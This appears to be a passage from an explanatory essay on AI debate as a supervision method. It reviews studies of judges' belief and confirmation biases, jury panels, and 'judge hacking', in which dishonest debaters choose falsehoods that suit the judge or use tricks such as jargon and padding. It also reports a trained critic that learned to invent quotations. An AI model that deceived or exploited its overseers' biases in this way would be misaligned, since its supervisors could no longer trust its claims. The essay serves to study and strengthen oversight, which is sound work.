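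Carro and colleagues also had a separate group read a debate and then answer a question about a different point within the same topic. These people were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the question they had answered before the debate. The debate may have corrected some people's general belief about the topic, but the difference was too small to be sure. A general belief connects many facts, so evidence about any of them can correct it, but the contents of one overwritten log may not be connected to other facts in this way.

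Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy after debate but not after consultancy. A single consultant raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Of everyone who had judged the point they read about in a debate, 61% were right, compared with three quarters of the 28% who were at least 85% confident. An administrator who left the less confident verdicts open would make fewer mistakes on questions like these. Confidence would be a much worse guide if debaters picked their falsehoods to suit the judge.

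### When the judge is a model

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%, a drop that is almost certainly not due to chance. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so they had less to gain from one than people did.

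Carro and colleagues then instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it held the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it held the false one. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, and its accuracy with the false belief fell from 17% to 6%. Belief bias would produce this divergence. Debate improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief, but only from 4% to 20%.

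Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its prior belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when that belief was false. This is probably because every debate includes an argument for the judge's prior belief, while half of all consultancies include only an argument against it.

We shouldn't read too much into these results, because a model that stuck to a false belief may have been following its instructions. The instructions told models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. An assigned belief also doesn't always make a model a worse judge. Rahman and colleagues found that giving AI judges human backgrounds and beliefs raised their accuracy after debate to 78.5%, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without them.

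### Believing the AI that is usually right

A judge may also have a prior about who is speaking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Unlike belief bias, it also affects which evidence people look for and notice.

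In the first of two studies, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that had answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. The arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a 4-point loss in accuracy on the questions it got right would cancel a 12-point gain on the ones it got wrong.

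In the second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Unlike our administrator, these participants could check facts, but checking didn't stop them from believing the AI was probably right.

Recchia and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare any method of supervision with accepting the AI's answer. For the log, the administrator could compare the debate's accuracy with that of whichever AI usually reports on backups. If that AI is right 75% of the time, a debate that leads to the right verdict 70% of the time is worse than accepting the AI's report, even if it improves on the administrator's own guess.

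### More judges, and judges who differ

A company might try to reduce the effect of one administrator's beliefs by asking several people. If each of three judges is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The same reasoning extends to larger panels:

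| Each judge is right | Panel of 3 | Panel of 7 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 87% | over 99% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 44% of the time | 41% | 37% | 11% |

According to the Condorcet jury theorem, adding judges makes the majority verdict more accurate if each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is wrong more than half the time.

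Carro and colleagues' results with human judges follow this pattern. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes, although the members had never spoken to each other. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. It rose from 67% to 83% in groups where most members had the correct general belief, but from 19% to only 42% where most had the wrong one, which was no better than people with the wrong belief did alone.

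Weighted voting, in which each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence, did slightly better. One judge with a confidence of 90 can outvote two at 40. After the debate, weighted groups were right 65% of the time, the highest figure for any human condition. But the lead over ordinary voting came from only two of the 72 groups, and groups whose members held mostly wrong beliefs were still right only 44% of the time.

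Discussion barely changed the accuracy of human judges, which went from 63% to 62% when groups discussed a debate for up to ten minutes. It could make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave most of the copies in each panel the same belief. In panels of three, outnumbered copies gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, and using seven copies instead of three made no clear difference.

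Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer only 11% of the time when they were right, compared with 28% when they were wrong. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the variety of models or of backgrounds explains the improvement.

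Even different models may share most of their mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three 89.61%. Taking the majority gained almost nothing because the strongest judges tended to misjudge the same answers. One reason to expect this, given in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, is that AI systems often share training data and methods, and sometimes even weights.

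Carro and colleagues were testing a proposal by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, whose 2026 paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* is about debates that narrow to a leaf claim. As Carro and colleagues describe it, the paper argues that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. It also predicts that a larger jury won't help when its members share a bias. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a related paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI and argues that cognitive science should help to address them.

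The proposal matters most when a debater can look for claims that the judges will get wrong. Suppose Bob can choose among nine false causes for the backup failure. Each judge has a 20% chance of believing any given one, and Bob knows which ones each judge would believe. He wins if at least one of the nine would convince a majority of the judges.

| Number of judges | Chance Bob finds a winning falsehood if judges err independently | Chance if all judges make the same errors |
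|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 3 | 63% | 87% |
| 7 | 26% | 87% |

It is much harder for Bob to find a falsehood that will persuade a panel of seven independent judges than one that will persuade a single judge, but seven judges who think alike are no better than one. Real panels will be somewhere in between. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for fixed statements, so their experiments measure how panels cope with ordinary falsehoods, not with the worst falsehood a debater could find. They note that, according to Voudouris, Witte and Akata, the worst case is what matters.

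For the overwritten log, diversity can correct a bad prior but can't replace the missing evidence. If all the administrators have watched many disks die, they may agree on 80% and all be wrong. Adding colleagues who know that only one in five failed backups leaves a disk error could change the panel's verdict and raise its accuracy from 20% to 80%. A panel that uses only the transcript can't do better than that, because the accuracy limit applies to panels too. To exceed it, someone on the panel would have to know something about that particular night, such as that the drive was clicking.

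### Why some arguments carried information

The participants in Carro and colleagues' study couldn't consult any sources, yet the debates moved them towards the truth. They probably weren't spotting liars by their manner, since research on lie detection finds that people do this only slightly better than chance. Other explanations are more plausible, but most of them wouldn't apply to the log.

False claims can clash with things the judge already knows. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater said that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the American ban kept it off profitable routes. The dishonest one replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Many people have heard of Concorde, and a judge who forgot it when answering the first question might remember it on seeing the name, which would refute the dishonest debater's case. These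 judges could check some claims against their own memories, so those claims weren't strictly unverifiable. Alice can't remind the administrator of the log in this way, because the administrator has no memory of it.

The dishonest debaters may also have been bad at lying. Recchia and colleagues mention that a model may argue poorly for wrong answers if its developers have rewarded it for truthful ones. Carro and colleagues instructed each debater to keep to a consistent view of the topic, because they expected models trained to be truthful to drift towards the same position in different words. None of these models had been trained to beat the judges they faced. But a critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against a weakened judge learned to invent quotations.

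The dishonest debaters could not choose their falsehoods either. The researchers wrote one false statement for each question, and the debater had to defend it without knowing what the judge believed. A debater that could choose might have looked for a falsehood that fitted the judge's beliefs, as models did when choosing sides in the earlier experiment with described judges. In the debates between people about hidden stories, Michael and colleagues found that dishonest debaters had also appealed to a judge's false intuition in 29% of the mistaken verdicts.

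Judges can change their verdicts for reasons other than evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They found that tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 points towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right. Tricks that work equally well for both sides can't explain why Carro and colleagues' judges became more accurate. But they could replace one mistake with another and make it look as though the debate had overcome the judge's prior.

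These results show that a judge's prior belief doesn't always decide a debate about facts the judge can't look up. They don't contradict the accuracy limit for the log, because Carro and colleagues' judges had relevant knowledge and the debaters were probably far from perfect liars. Still, the prior strongly influenced verdicts. In both studies, about three quarters of verdicts after debate matched the judge's first answer, and in Carro and colleagues' study, people with the wrong general belief were still 26 points less accurate after debate than people with the right one.

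### What an experiment on the log would need

To test an isolated fact, researchers would have to make sure that nothing the judge knew and no surviving record was relevant to it. They could write a program that generates backup logs and puts a disk error in 30% of them at random. Both debaters would read a log, then the program would delete it. The debaters could say anything about the log but would have no verified quotations to show the judge.

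The researchers would also need to control the judge's prior separately from the base rate. They could show half of the judges a history in which 80% of failures left a disk error, and the other half a history in which 20% did. If the prior decides the verdict, the first group should mostly uphold the claim and the second should mostly reject it, whether or not the log contained an error. A third group should give verdicts without reading any debate, so that the researchers can measure how much the debate changes verdicts.

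The debaters would have to be skilled at debate. Ideally they would train against the same kind of judge and know which history that judge had seen. In one version they would argue over a yes-or-no question, and in another they could name any cause they liked. Comparing the two would let researchers measure how much it helps a dishonest debater to choose which falsehood to defend. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that designers can always observe which questions trained debaters end up putting to the judge. Researchers could collect those questions and measure how often judges get them wrong.

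None of the experiments described so far meets all of these conditions. Khan and colleagues' debates without quotations came fairly close to meeting them, but the dishonest debaters often conceded. In their 2024 study of weak judges, Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that the judge got wrong. Twelve were logic problems, and nearly all of those mistakes came from the judge's faulty reasoning. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. Half of those involved ambiguous questions, and only one was impossible to judge without verified outside information. That debate is the closest match to Alice and Bob's argument. Because the sample was small and included only mistakes, we can't infer how common such debates are.

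Researchers would mainly compare how often judges uphold "disk error" when it is true and when it is false. If the debaters play perfectly, the two rates should be equal. With 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points. A larger gap would mean honest debaters were doing something the liars hadn't yet learned to copy. The researchers could then train the debaters for longer and see whether the gap closed.
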